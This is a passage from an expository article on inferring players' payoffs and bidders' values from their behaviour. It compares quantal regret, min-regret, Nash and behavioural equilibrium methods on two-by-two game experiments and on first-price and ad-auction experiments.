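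The best argument for keeping λ fixed is that more data should not make an analyst certain of a conclusion from a model that is only roughly right. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, develop a method based on this idea. One of their examples tests whether an experiment succeeds half the time, when small faults in the data could shift the success rate by about 0.02. They treat *n* observations as if there were only

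$$\frac{1}{1/n+1/1250}$$

of them. With 100 observations, the analyst counts about 93, so the result is close to that of an ordinary analysis. With a million, the analyst counts about 1,248, and some uncertainty always remains.

Quantal regret similarly limits how much a long record can count, and the 3% in the rule of thumb resembles Miller and Dunson's tolerance of 0.02. But their method gives less weight to short records, whereas quantal regret with a fixed λ gives 100 rounds the same weight as a million. An analyst could borrow their approach by starting with λ near zero and raising it towards 3 as the record grows. The estimate would then stay near the middle of the range until there was enough data to justify moving it.

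Lomys and Magnolfi take the opposite approach and allow less regret as the number of rounds increases. If an analyst likewise let λ in quantal regret rise with the square root of the number of rounds, λ would go from 3 at 200 rounds to 95 at 200,000 rounds, and the estimate would be 13.6. Raising λ this way would be reasonable if the row players' regret had fallen by the same factor. But if they kept playing with the same frequencies, their regret at the true value would still be 0.33, and the larger λ would only move the estimate further from 10.

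### Whole sequences and single choices

Under quantal response, players don't always choose the best action, but they are more likely to choose better ones. Quantal regret applies the same idea to a player's whole record of actions instead of to each choice. Nekipelov and colleagues assume that regret over the record is low, while Nisan and Noti assume only that records with lower regret are more likely.

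Both regret methods therefore allow for players who are still learning or have mistaken beliefs. But quantal regret does not usefully describe how the player chooses in any particular round, because its probability model would imply nearly random play in the small game.

The methods also differ in the data they use: the logit estimate depends only on the overall frequencies of Up and Left, while regret depends on how often the players played each combination of actions. Suppose the row player still goes Up in 11% of rounds and the column player still goes Left in 68%, but every Up happens in a round when the column player goes Left. The logit estimate stays at 10.8, while the quantal regret estimate rises from 10.2 to 11.4. If every Up happens when the column player goes Right, the quantal regret estimate falls to 7.1.

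This sensitivity is useful if the row player can anticipate the column player's moves. A row player who goes Up mainly when the column player is about to go Left probably values Up-Left highly. But if the row player cannot anticipate those moves, any such pattern is a coincidence and should be ignored, as it is in the logit estimate.

Quantal regret is easier to apply to a new setting than the behavioural equilibrium models Noti compared it with. Noti points out that the procedure is the same for a two-by-two game and an auction, because the analyst only has to calculate what each fixed action would have earned. She had to derive a separate estimation procedure for each equilibrium model, and in two of them the unknown payoff had no explicit formula.

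## How accurate are the methods in two-by-two games?

A laboratory experiment can test the methods because the experimenters choose the payoffs and can compare every estimate with them. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, had 864 students at the University of Bonn play 12 games, one of which is the small game from the earlier examples. Each student played only one game, for 200 rounds, in a group of four row players and four column players whom a computer paired at random each round. The students knew all the payoffs, saw their opponent's choice after each round and earned 1.6 cents per point. Including a fee for attending, they earned about €24 on average.

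Six of the games are constant-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Twelve groups played each of these games and six groups played each of the others, for a total of 108 groups. Every game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomize between their actions, so an analyst who assumes Nash play never has to choose among equilibria.

### Hiding one payoff at a time

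Nisan and Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs, estimated it from a group's play and the other seven payoffs, and compared the estimate with the true value. They repeated this for every payoff and every group. They restricted all estimates to between 0 and 22, the lowest and highest payoffs in the experiment.

Two statistics measure the accuracy of the estimates. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so an error of 8 adds 16 times as much to that average as an error of 2. The hit rate is the share of estimates within 3 points of the true value. The amount of data used for each estimate was also varied.

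| Data behind each estimate | Measure | Nash | Min-regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | RMSE | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| One group | Hit rate | 69% | 75% | 82% |
| One person | RMSE | 4.72 | 3.40 | 2.95 |
| One person | Hit rate | 57% | 73% | 73% |
| All groups that played the game | RMSE | 3.12 | 2.91 | 2.01 |
| All groups that played the game | Hit rate | 73% | 77% | 82% |

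With one group's data, quantal regret had about a third less error than the Nash method, a highly significant difference. Min-regret was slightly more accurate than Nash only because of rounding. Nisan and Noti tried only whole numbers as candidate values, and the best whole number tends to lie on the flatter side of the regret curve, which is usually the side with the true value. When they used steps of 0.001 instead, min-regret and Nash both had an RMSE of 3.413. The finer steps raised the error of quantal regret slightly, from 2.29 to 2.32.

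Pooling 6 or 12 groups reduced the errors only a little, so most of the error in the group estimates must come from the models of behaviour rather than a shortage of data.

Treating four people as one player may add some error. In *Maxent in Experimental 2×2 Population Games*, Xu and Wang (2012) counted how many people in each group chose each action in each round, and compared the counts with those expected if everyone in the same role chose independently with the same probability. The two differed significantly in 27 of the 108 groups, when chance alone would produce about five. In these 27 groups, the counts varied less than expected, which could happen if some people usually chose Up and others usually chose Down.

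Quantal regret had the lowest error in 11 of the 12 games. In the other game, both players choose each action roughly half the time at equilibrium, and all three methods had an error of about 1.

All three methods did worst in a game that Selten and Chmura made from the small game by adding 4 to both of the row player's payoffs under Right and both of the column player's payoffs under Up. This doesn't change how much either player gains by switching actions, so the Nash equilibrium and the QRE stay the same, but people played the two games differently.

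| | Up | Left | Nash estimate of x | Logit estimate of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small game | 7.9% | 69.0% | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Same game with 4 added | 14.1% | 56.4% | 16.7 | 13.7 |

The true *x* is 10 in both games. With the added points, the players' combined payoff is no longer constant, which gives them a reason to cooperate. In a pilot study with a different game of this kind, participants often said they had tried to cooperate. None of the methods allows for such motives, and quantal regret's error was also higher in the game with the added points, at 4.02 compared with 3.01 in the small game.

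### Three more models of behaviour

Nash and min-regret are weak baselines for quantal regret, which is designed around human error, so Noti compared it with four equilibrium models from behavioural economics, including QRE. Selten and Chmura had used all four to predict how people would play. Noti used them to infer the hidden payoff from how people played.

In an action-sampling equilibrium, each player remembers a random sample of the opponents' past actions and best responds to it. Players make mistakes because samples can be misleading. Suppose a row player in the small game remembers 12 actions, and the column players go Left 68% of the time. If *x* is a little below 11, Up is the best response only to a sample with at least 11 Lefts, so the probability of Up is 6.5%. If *x* is a little above 11, ten Lefts are enough, and the probability rises to 21%. If *x* is exactly 11, ten Lefts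 produce a tie, which the player breaks at random, and the probability is 13.6%. This is the closest the model can get to the observed 11% frequency of Up, so the estimate of *x* is 11.

A payoff-sampling equilibrium requires less knowledge of the game. Each player remembers a few payoffs from each of their own actions and chooses the action with the higher total. With six payoffs from each action and *x* = 10, the row player chooses Up only if the column player chose Left in all six remembered plays of Up, which happens about 10% of the time. The estimate of *x* from the same data is 10.8.

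In impulse-balance equilibrium, players look back after each round instead of optimising. If the other action would have given a higher payoff, they feel an impulse towards it equal to the difference. Losses count double, where a loss is any shortfall below what the player could have guaranteed. In the small game, Down guarantees the row player 9, so the model halves the part of any payoff above 9, which has the same effect as doubling the losses.

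At Up-Right, the row player gets 0 and could have had 10, so the impulse towards Down is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. At Down-Left, the impulse towards Up is (*x* − 9)/2. In equilibrium, the average impulses in the two directions are equal:

$$0.11\times0.32\times9.5=0.89\times0.68\times\frac{x-9}{2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x\approx10.1.$$

Noti's paper omits the row player's own frequencies, 0.11 and 0.89, from this condition. Without them, the estimate would be 17.9. The omission is probably a misprint, because impulse balance did better than Nash overall, which would be unlikely with errors that large.

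| Method | RMSE | Hit rate | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% | 1.58 |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% | 1.72 |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85% | 1.97 |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82% | 2.20 |
| QRE | 2.82 | 83% | 2.20 |
| Nash | 3.41 | 69% | 2.32 |

All four behavioural methods were significantly more accurate than Nash. Quantal regret had the lowest RMSE, though its lead was statistically significant only against impulse balance, but it had the lowest hit rate apart from Nash. Noti explains that the behavioural methods' estimates were often very close to the truth but sometimes far off, while quantal regret had fewer near-exact estimates and fewer large errors.

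### Where the large errors come from

The group used in the earlier examples shows the same pattern. The table shows the results of applying three of the methods to each of the group's eight payoffs, one at a time, using the rounded frequencies given earlier.

| Hidden payoff | Truth | Nash | QRE | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player, Up-Left | 10 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Row player, Up-Right | 0 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
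| Row player, Down-Left | 9 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Row player, Down-Right | 10 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Column player, Up-Left | 8 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
| Column player, Up-Right | 18 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Column player, Down-Left | 9 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Column player, Down-Right | 8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| **RMSE** | | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| **Within 3 of the truth** | | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The QRE method has more hits than quantal regret, but it misses two of the column player's payoffs by 8.4. The column players went Left in 68% of rounds, although Right earned 0.21 more a round. Under the logit rule, the action chosen more often must have the higher average payoff, so the method infers that Left earned 0.72 more a round. Its estimate of the difference in average payoff is therefore off by 0.93.

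How much this matters depends on which payoff is hidden. The column player's payoffs under Down affect 89% of rounds, so changing one of them by about 1 shifts the average by 0.93. The payoffs under Up affect only 11% of rounds, so one of them has to change by 8.4 to shift the average by the same amount.

Quantal regret limits such errors because its estimate of a rarely received payoff stays closer to the middle of the range. This helps when the QRE estimate is far off, as it is for the column player's payoffs under Up. But it also raises the estimate of the row player's payoff at Up-Right to 5.4, when the true payoff is 0 and the QRE estimate is 1.7.

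The table also shows that the eight estimates from a group are not independent. Under Nash and QRE, the errors come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, because raising a player's payoff from one action has the same effect on the comparison between the two actions as lowering the payoff from the other. A single misjudgement about the column player produces all four of that player's errors. Both papers use the group as the unit in their significance tests, which avoids overstating the evidence.

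The choice between RMSE and the hit rate depends on the purpose. An analyst who wants most estimates to be roughly right might prefer action sampling. If a few very wrong values could lead to an expensive decision, quantal regret is safer.

### How much of the lead comes from averaging?

Quantal regret averages over all payoffs from 0 to 22, while the other methods pick the value that best fits their model. (The sampling methods do a little averaging, because Noti takes the midpoint when a range of values fits equally well.) When the data are not very informative, an average tends to have a lower RMSE than a single best-fitting value, whatever the model of behaviour. Part of quantal regret's lead may therefore come from averaging rather than from its use of regret.

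An analyst who ignored the data and always guessed 11, the middle of the range, would have an RMSE of 6.12 and a hit rate of 35%, far worse than any of the methods. Neither paper reports these figures, but they follow from the 12 payoff tables that Xu and Wang list. Guessing 11 does poorly because the average payoff in the experiment is only 6.5. Always guessing 6.5 would give an RMSE of 4.17, but an analyst could not know that average without seeing the hidden payoffs. Quantal regret's accuracy therefore can't come just from staying near the middle of the range.

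Averaging could still help by reducing the largest errors. Suppose an analyst uses the QRE method on the group above but allows for error in the model by assuming that each estimated difference in average payoff has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then averages over hidden payoffs from 0 to 22. The two worst estimates improve from 16.4 to 13.1 and from 9.6 to 10.4, and the RMSE falls from 4.3 to 3.5, which removes more than half of quantal regret's lead in this group.

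The result depends on an arbitrary standard deviation. When it is 0.5, the RMSE is 4.1. We also can't tell from one group what would happen in the other 107. The comparison in Noti's paper changes both the model of behaviour and the way of getting an estimate from it, so it's unclear which change made quantal regret more accurate. A fair test would average over the same range for every model.

### Parameters fitted to the same data

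The behavioural methods also had an advantage, because the hidden payoffs had helped to determine their parameters. The QRE precision of 1.05 and the sample sizes of 12 actions and 6 payoffs are the values that best fit these same 12 games.

A wrong parameter can undo the benefit of a behavioural model. Selten and Chmura originally reported a best-fitting precision of 8.84 and a best sample of seven actions. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and corrected errors in the calculations. With the original precision, the QRE estimate of *x* in the small game would be 13.4, almost the same as the Nash estimate, instead of 10.8.

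The correction also changed the ranking of the models as predictors of play. Selten and Chmura had ranked impulse balance first and QRE well behind it. In the corrected analysis, Nash clearly fits worst and the other four perform about equally well. In their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games* (2011), Selten, Chmura and Goerg accepted the corrections but maintained that the two sampling models still did better than QRE.

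They also pointed out how much the parameters vary. Across four sets of estimates, from this experiment and two earlier ones, the QRE precision ranges from 0 to 3.62, the action sample size from 1 to 12, and the payoff sample size from 1 to 6. An analyst who borrowed a parameter from another experiment could therefore do much worse than Noti did.

The design of the games also makes a single precision work better than it might elsewhere. In each game, the row player gains by choosing one action against Left and the other against Right, and the column player gains by choosing one action against Up and the other against Down. Selten and Chmura (2005) note in the working paper *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games* that each player's two gains always add up to 11. The stakes are thus about the same size in all 12 games, so the test doesn't show how a fixed precision would perform if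 the stakes varied.

Quantal regret relied less on the hidden payoffs. Nisan and Noti set its regret-aversion parameter to 3 using their rule of thumb, although the same rule gives about 5 if the typical value is the actual average payoff of 6.5. The most accurate setting was 3.3. The choice of 3 does not seem to explain quantal regret's advantage, since the method was more accurate than Nash and min-regret over a wide range of settings. It also had the lowest RMSE when Noti set the parameter for each game using only the other 11 games.

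When Noti tried ranges wider than 0 to 22, impulse balance became less accurate than Nash, but her other conclusions did not change.

### When min-regret wins

In a constant-sum game, an analyst who knows the total payoff needs to estimate four payoffs instead of eight, and can use both players' behaviour to estimate each one. Nisan and Noti tried this on the six constant-sum games and limited each estimate to between zero and the game's total.

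| | Nash | Min-regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, players treated separately | 3.06 | 2.90 | 2.33 |
| RMSE, players combined | 2.35 | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| Hit rate, players combined | 76% | 93% | 85% |

Every method improved, but min-regret improved most and overtook quantal regret. Its estimates of the row player's payoff at Down-Left in the small game, where the true value is 9, help to explain why. The estimate from the row player's behaviour alone is 5.3. The column player's behaviour gives an estimate of 9.2 for their own payoff at Down-Left, which implies 8.8 for the row player because the two payoffs add up to 18.

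The sum of the two players' regrets is lowest at a candidate value of 8.8. Between 5.3 and 8.8, the column player's regret falls faster than the row player's rises, so the more informative player determines the estimate. Averaging 5.3 and 8.8 would give 7.0. The quantal regret estimate from the combined curve is 8.0, because it also gives weight to lower values. Once the combined data identify the payoff fairly well, averaging over the other candidates makes the estimate worse.

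Which of the two regret methods is more accurate therefore depends on how much the data reveal about the hidden payoff. Quantal regret is more accurate when the regret curve is nearly flat on one side, which makes its minimum a poor guide to the payoff. Min-regret can be more accurate when a second player's behaviour corrects the first player's errors. Advertisers' behaviour in an auction rarely allows this correction, because one advertiser's value for a click does not determine another's.

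## How accurate are the methods in auctions with known values?

In an auction experiment, the experimenter assigns each bidder a value and pays the winner the difference between that value and the price. Researchers can therefore compare each method's estimates with the assigned values, as they did in the two-by-two games. Bajari and Hortacsu tested the methods on first-price auctions, and their results are the strongest evidence in favour of assuming equilibrium. Nisan and Noti found that quantal regret was much more accurate than the equilibrium methods in ad auctions.

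### Why people overbid in first-price auctions

If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, risk-neutral bidders in the equilibrium of a first-price auction bid two-thirds of their values against two rivals and five-sixths against five. People in experiments usually bid more than this, so an analyst who assumes a risk-neutral equilibrium overestimates their values. For example, if three bidders each bid 80% of their values, someone who values the item at $15 bids $12. The first-price formula adds half of the bid to itself, which gives an estimated value of $18.

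The usual explanation is risk aversion, which makes people give up some profit for a better chance of winning. If everyone's utility is the square root of profit, the equilibrium bid for someone with a value of $15 is $12.

Quantal response offers another explanation. Bidders sometimes bid too much and sometimes too little, but they more often make the mistake that loses them less money. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) tested this in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* with two versions of an experiment, one of which made overbidding cheaper. People overbid in both, but more often in the one where it cost them less.

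Goeree and colleagues then fitted a model that combined mistakes with risk aversion. It closely matched both the average bids and their distribution, and the estimates were consistent across the two versions. A model in which people enjoyed winning fitted reasonably well, but significantly worse than the risk-aversion model, while one in which they misjudged probabilities was practically equivalent to the risk-aversion model.

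What the analyst should infer depends on which explanation is right. If the bidder in the example is risk-averse, the estimate of $18 is wrong. But if the bidder enjoys winning, $18 could be a fair estimate of what winning was worth, including the experimenter's $15.

Goeree and colleagues knew the bidders' values when they fitted their models. An analyst with field data has to use the same bids both to infer the values and to explain the overbidding, which is harder.

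### Four models of the same bids

Bajari and Hortacsu took their data from an experiment by the economists Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin. Eighteen MBA students at the University of Houston took part, six in each of three sessions. For every auction, each student received a new value between $0 and $30, with all amounts equally likely. The students submitted one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six, and a coin toss decided which applied. After each auction, the experimenters wrote the bids and values on a blackboard. Bajari and Hortacsu left out the first four of the 28 auctions in each session, leaving about 400 bids for each number of bidders.

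The lines fitted to each student's bids and known values imply that students bid about 81% of their value on average with three bidders and 87% with six. Compared with the risk-neutral equilibrium bid, these bids lowered the students' expected profit by an average of only 36 cents an auction with three bidders and 5 cents with six.

The same overbidding causes larger errors in the inferred values when there are fewer bidders. To infer a value, the formula increases the bid by half with three bidders, but only by a fifth with six. Bids at 81% of value with three bidders therefore lead to inferred values about 22% too high, while bids at 87% with six lead to inferred values about 4% too high.

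Neither risk aversion nor enjoyment of winning fully explains the bids. On a scale where 0 means risk neutrality and 0.5 means square-root utility, the students' average risk aversion was 0.53 with three bidders but only 0.22 with six. The same people made both bids with the same values, so a fixed attitude to risk should have given the same figure twice. If winning had given every student enjoyment worth, say, $2, all equilibrium bids would have been $2 higher. But almost all the fitted lines started close to zero, so students with very low values hardly overbid.

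Bajari and Hortacsu then hid the values and tried to recover them with four kinds of model:

- The risk-neutral equilibrium model has two versions. One treats all bidders as identical, and the other estimates a separate distribution of bids for each person.
- The risk-averse equilibrium model allows each bidder a different degree of risk aversion.
- In the learning model, bidders best respond to the bids they have seen so far.
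- In the quantal response model, risk-neutral bidders follow the logit rule. The analyst calculates the chance of winning from the observed bids and assumes that values are evenly spread between two unknown limits.

To measure accuracy, they compared the share of estimated values below each dollar amount with the share of true values below it. If half the true values are below $15 but only 40% of the estimates are, the gap at $15 is 10 percentage points. The table gives the average and largest gaps in percentage points. They did not calculate the largest gap for quantal response.

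| Model | Average gap, 3 bidders | Largest gap, 3 bidders | Average gap, 6 bidders | Largest gap, 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral equilibrium, identical bidders | 10.7 | 18.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Risk-neutral equilibrium, bidders differ | 3.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Risk-averse equilibrium | 1.6 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Learning | 13.2 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Quantal response | 11.8 | – | 10.5 | – |

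The risk-averse equilibrium model had the smallest average gap from the true distribution with both three and six bidders. Every model except quantal response did reasonably well with six bidders, but only the risk-averse model and the version that allowed bidders to differ came close with three.

These are good results for equilibrium-based inference. Although the students had taken part in only a couple of dozen auctions and visibly departed from the risk-neutral equilibrium, the analyst could recover the distribution of their values by assuming a suitable equilibrium. Individual estimates were also fairly accurate. In the version that allowed bidders to differ, the average difference between a student's estimated and assigned values was usually well under a dollar, although one student's estimates were more than 20% too high.

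### How much help did the equilibrium models need?

Both successful models relied on something an analyst in the field might not have. Bajari and Hortacsu first tried to estimate each student's risk aversion from the bids. In two of the three sessions, most estimates were above 1 and some were close to 4. An estimate above 1 implies that the student bid more than their value, but nobody in the experiment did. They therefore set risk aversion to 0.5 for everyone, a typical figure from earlier experiments in which the values were known.

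Bajari and Hortacsu found the other successful version by accident. In it, bidders draw their values from different distributions, although the experimenters had used the same distribution for everyone. They suggest that some students may have enjoyed winning more or been less attentive, but say they have no deep explanation. With six bidders, this version was slightly less accurate than the one with identical bidders, so an analyst who did not know the true values would have struggled to choose between them.

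In their 2003 working paper, Bajari and Hortacsu preferred the risk-neutral model with different bidders because it didn't need an outside estimate of risk aversion. In their 2005 article, they instead concluded that their risk-aversion model gives reasonable estimates.

The statistical test is also lenient. With about 400 bids, it rejects a model at the 5% level only if the largest gap exceeds about 9.5 points. The risk-averse model with three bidders barely passed.

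### Why did quantal response do badly?

The true values ran from $0 to $30. The quantal response estimates ran from $2.31 to $38.12 with three bidders and from $8.44 to $31.21 with six.

The assumption of risk neutrality at least partly explains the upper limit of $38.12. The equilibrium model with identical risk-neutral bidders had the same error, placing many values between $30 and $40. Its average gap with three bidders was 10.7 points, almost as large as the 11.8 for quantal response. Quantal response and the risk-averse equilibrium model differ in two assumptions, so comparing them overstates how much the logit rule reduces accuracy.

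With six bidders, the logit rule itself seems to be the problem. A bid of $10 beats five rivals only about 1% of the time, so someone with a value of $1 who bids $10 loses about 9 cents on average. At the estimated precision of 4.96, the logit rule predicts that they would bid $10 about two-thirds as often as $1. Students with low values instead bid close to their values, even though they had almost no chance of winning and little to lose from a careless bid. Under the logit rule, a low bid could come from someone with a value of $1 or $9, so the bids provide little information about the lower end of the distribution.

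Bajari and Hortacsu also added risk aversion to the quantal response model, a combination that had worked well for Goeree and colleagues, but the fit was extremely poor. Unlike Bajari and Hortacsu, Goeree and colleagues knew the bidders' values. When values are hidden, a wide spread of bids could come from a wide spread of values or from frequent mistakes. If every auction has the same number of bidders, the analyst cannot separate the two, because an equilibrium without mistakes can already account for the bids. Bajari and Hortacsu had data from auctions of two sizes, but this was not enough to estimate values, mistakes and risk aversion together.

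The learning model, which used only the earlier bids from a student's own session, gave values that were too low with three bidders and too high with six. The students may still have been learning, but they did not seem to learn in this way.

### Estimating risk aversion from a change in competition

If the same people face different amounts of competition, the analyst may not need to borrow an estimate of risk aversion. Suppose their values stay the same, and the middle bid is $12 with three bidders and $13.64 with six. Both bids should imply the same middle value, but the risk-neutral formula gives $18 for the first and $16.36 for the second. If the analyst halves the amount the formula adds to each bid, as square-root utility requires, both bids give $15.

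Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, applied this idea to another experiment with known values. In each round, three students at Ohio State University first bid separately. Two of them then bid jointly against the third, using the higher of their two values. Most bidders therefore faced different competition while their own values stayed the same.

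Assuming risk neutrality again made the estimated values too high. Allowing for risk aversion made them much more accurate, and a statistical test could not distinguish the distributions estimated with the more advanced risk-averse models from the true ones. The most accurate model used economic theory to restrict the shape of the utility function without assuming a particular formula for it. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto left out learning and quantal response because researchers seldom use them to study real auctions. Their results therefore support risk-averse over risk-neutral equilibrium, but do not show whether equilibrium is more accurate than its behavioural alternatives.

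Overbidding also occurs outside experiments in which students play for small amounts. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied an online advertising platform that switched from second-price to first-price auctions. Bidders lowered their bids after the switch, but not by enough given the competition they faced. An analyst who assumed that the new bids were best responses would overestimate how much those bidders valued the ads.

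### An ad auction every second

Noti and Nisan ran their ad-auction experiment with Ilan Yaniv and published it in 2014. It had 120 participants in groups of five, and each group competed in 1,500 auctions, one every second for 25 minutes. Players could change their bids at any time. Each player had a fixed value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. The five advertising positions had a 38%, 29%, 20%, 11% and 2% chance of a click, and the highest bidder got the best position.

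Half the groups used VCG auctions, in which bidders can do no better than bid their own value, and half used GSP auctions, in which they should usually bid less than their value. Within each format, half the groups knew their values and the other half had to work them out from their earnings. Nobody saw the other players' values or bids.

Players changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under VCG when they knew their values. But towards the end, the allocation of positions still achieved about 90–95% of the highest possible total value. Nisan and Noti point out that the bids must therefore have contained a good deal of information about the values, even though the players were not in equilibrium.

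Regret fell over time, most quickly at the start. In the second half of the session, average regret was less than 6% of the profit players could have made with the best fixed bid for those with the highest value, and more than 50% for those with the lowest. The difference was smaller in coins because low-value players had little to gain. If everyone bid their value under VCG, a player with a value of 21 would earn 0.42 coins per auction and one with a value of 45 would earn 6.30.

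Low-value players had high regret because they overbid. Sensible bids nearly always left them in the worst positions, and Nisan and Noti suggest that this frustrated them and made them keep trying to win. The experimenters assigned the values at random, so differences in education or ability cannot explain the pattern.

A made-up example shows how overbidding distorts the estimates. Suppose a player in a VCG auction has a value of 21 and bids 20 half the time and 30 the other half, while the other four players always bid their values. A bid of 20 wins the bottom position, which is worth 0.42 coins and costs nothing. A bid of 30 wins the next position up, which is worth 2.31 coins but costs 2.43. The player earns 0.15 coins on average, so its regret is 0.27 coins, or 64% of the best attainable profit of 0.42.

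For someone with a value of 27, both positions would be equally profitable, so switching between them would cause no regret. The min-regret estimate is therefore 27. The equilibrium estimate is the average bid, 25. The quantal regret estimate is 23 with Nisan and Noti's settings, which are candidate values from 1 to 60 and a regret-aversion parameter of 1. It is lower because regret rises slowly as the candidate value falls below 27 and more quickly at high values. If the candidates started at 10, the estimate would be 25.7.

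### Errors in the ad auctions

In their first comparison, Nisan and Noti used only the second half of each session and measured errors as a percentage of the true value. Under VCG, the RMSE was 23.37% for min-regret and 23.38% for the average bid. Averaging the two estimates for each player reduced the error only to 21.73%.

Under GSP, min-regret had an RMSE of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% for Athey and Nekipelov's equilibrium method and 30.6% for Varian's. Only the difference from Varian's method was statistically significant. Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium therefore gave estimates that were at least as accurate, but not much more so.

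All the methods were least accurate for low-value players. Under VCG, the error was around 40% for players with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. Under GSP, the min-regret estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value, or almost 29 coins instead of 21.

Nisan and Noti then added quantal regret to the comparison and used all 1,500 auctions. In the next table, the RMSE is in coins and the hit rate is the share of estimates within 6 coins of the truth. The last row shows the results of ignoring the bids and always guessing 33, the average of the five values. This guess misses by 12, 6, 0, 6 and 12 coins, which gives an RMSE of about 8.5.

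| Method | RMSE, VCG | Hit rate, VCG | RMSE, GSP | Hit rate, GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: average bid | 6.46 | 62% | – | – |
| Equilibrium: Varian | – | – | 9.73 | 48% |
| Equilibrium: Athey and Nekipelov | – | – | 9.87 | 42% |
| Min-regret | 6.26 | 63% | 8.02 | 57% |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 82% | 5.09 | 82% |
| Always guessing 33 | 8.49 | 60% | 8.49 | 60% |

Under GSP, both equilibrium methods did worse than always guessing 33, the average value. An analyst would not know that average, but guessing 30.5, the middle of the candidate range, would also have been more accurate than either method, with an RMSE of about 8.8. Min-regret was only slightly better than guessing. Quantal regret had 40% less error than guessing 33, and its advantage over every other method was statistically significant in both formats.

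The equilibrium methods might do better once players have some experience, so Nisan and Noti repeated the comparison using only the last 750 auctions. The RMSE under GSP fell to 8.00 for Varian's method and 7.96 for Athey and Nekipelov's, slightly better than the constant guess. It fell to 6.60 for min-regret and 4.46 for quantal regret. The hit rates and the average errors in coins show a similar pattern.

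| Method, second half only | Average error, VCG | Hit rate, VCG | Average error, GSP | Hit rate, GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: average bid | 5.04 | 62% | – | – |
| Equilibrium: Varian | – | – | 6.02 | 62% |
| Equilibrium: Athey and Nekipelov | – | – | 5.83 | 57% |
| Min-regret | 5.00 | 73% | 5.08 | 63% |
| Quantal regret | 2.63 | 88% | 3.23 | 92% |
| Always guessing 33 | 7.20 | 60% | 7.20 | 60% |

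Quantal regret also had the lowest RMSE whether or not players knew their values. It had the lowest RMSE for each individual value too, except for players with a value of 33 under VCG, for whom min-regret was more accurate.

### Was the test fair to the other methods?

Quantal regret was more accurate than min-regret for the lowest-value players under GSP because it moved their estimates down from min-regret's average of about 29 coins towards their true value of 21. It could do this because their regret curves were flatter on the low side. The middle of the candidate range, 30.5, was close to the average value of 33, so estimates near the middle would have avoided large errors. This cannot be the main reason for quantal regret's success, however, because its estimates for these players improved by moving away from the middle.

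The range of candidate values and the regret-aversion parameter still affected how far the estimates moved. Nisan and Noti followed their rule of thumb and set the parameter to 1, so one extra coin of regret per auction cuts a candidate value's weight to 37%. But one coin is more than twice what a player with a value of 21 could earn in an auction if everyone bid their value. Many candidate values for such a player therefore get similar weights, and the ends of the range strongly influence the average. A setting of about 0.5 was the most accurate, but quantal regret did better than the other methods across widely varying settings.

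The ad auctions are also not an independent test of quantal regret, because the regret curves from this experiment suggested the idea. The two-by-two games are more independent evidence, because other researchers had run them for a different purpose.

The equilibrium methods might do better on data from another ad-auction experiment. In *Online ad auctions*, McLaughlin and Friedman also compared VCG and GSP with human bidders, and found that the equilibrium predictions of Varian and of Edelman and colleagues described the data well overall. They tested predictions of behaviour rather than estimates of values, but their results suggest that the continual bid changes and poor fit in the 2014 experiment may not be typical.

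### Why do the two sets of results differ?

The simplest equilibrium method was about equally inaccurate in both experiments. With three bidders in a first-price auction, assuming risk neutrality and identical bidders made the inferred values about 22% too high. Under VCG, using the average bid as the estimate gave an RMSE of 22% of the true value. Equilibrium looks better in the first-price results because Bajari and Hortacsu could improve on the simplest version by allowing for risk aversion or for differences between bidders.

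No similar correction is available under VCG. Bidding one's value is best there whatever one's attitude to risk, so risk aversion does not explain why low-value players bid too much. Under GSP, unlike VCG, the analyst also faces a difficult choice among equilibria, and only 13% of the auctions fitted Varian's equilibrium without some adjustment to the data. These problems may partly explain the larger errors under GSP, but they cannot explain those under VCG.

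The players' situations also differed. The MBA students had time to think about each bid and saw everyone's bids afterwards. They also received a new value for every auction, so a student with a low value could expect a better one next time. In the ad auctions, a player with a value of 21 kept it for 25 minutes, always against four people with higher values. This may have encouraged the persistent overbidding that leads to errors in equilibrium-based estimates.

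Experience explains only part of the difference. Leaving out the first half of the ad auctions reduced the errors of both equilibrium methods under GSP by nearly a fifth, but the error of the average bid under VCG stayed almost the same, at 6.51 coins.

Bajari and Hortacsu also set the methods an easier task. They judged each model by how well it recovered the distribution of values among all the students, where mistakes about individuals can cancel out. If an analyst estimated one student's value of $10 as $20 and another's value of $20 as $10, the estimated distribution would still be exactly right. Nisan and Noti compared each player's estimate with that player's own value, so every mistake counted. The distribution is enough for a seller to set a reserve price, but checking whether the right advertiser won requires the individual values.

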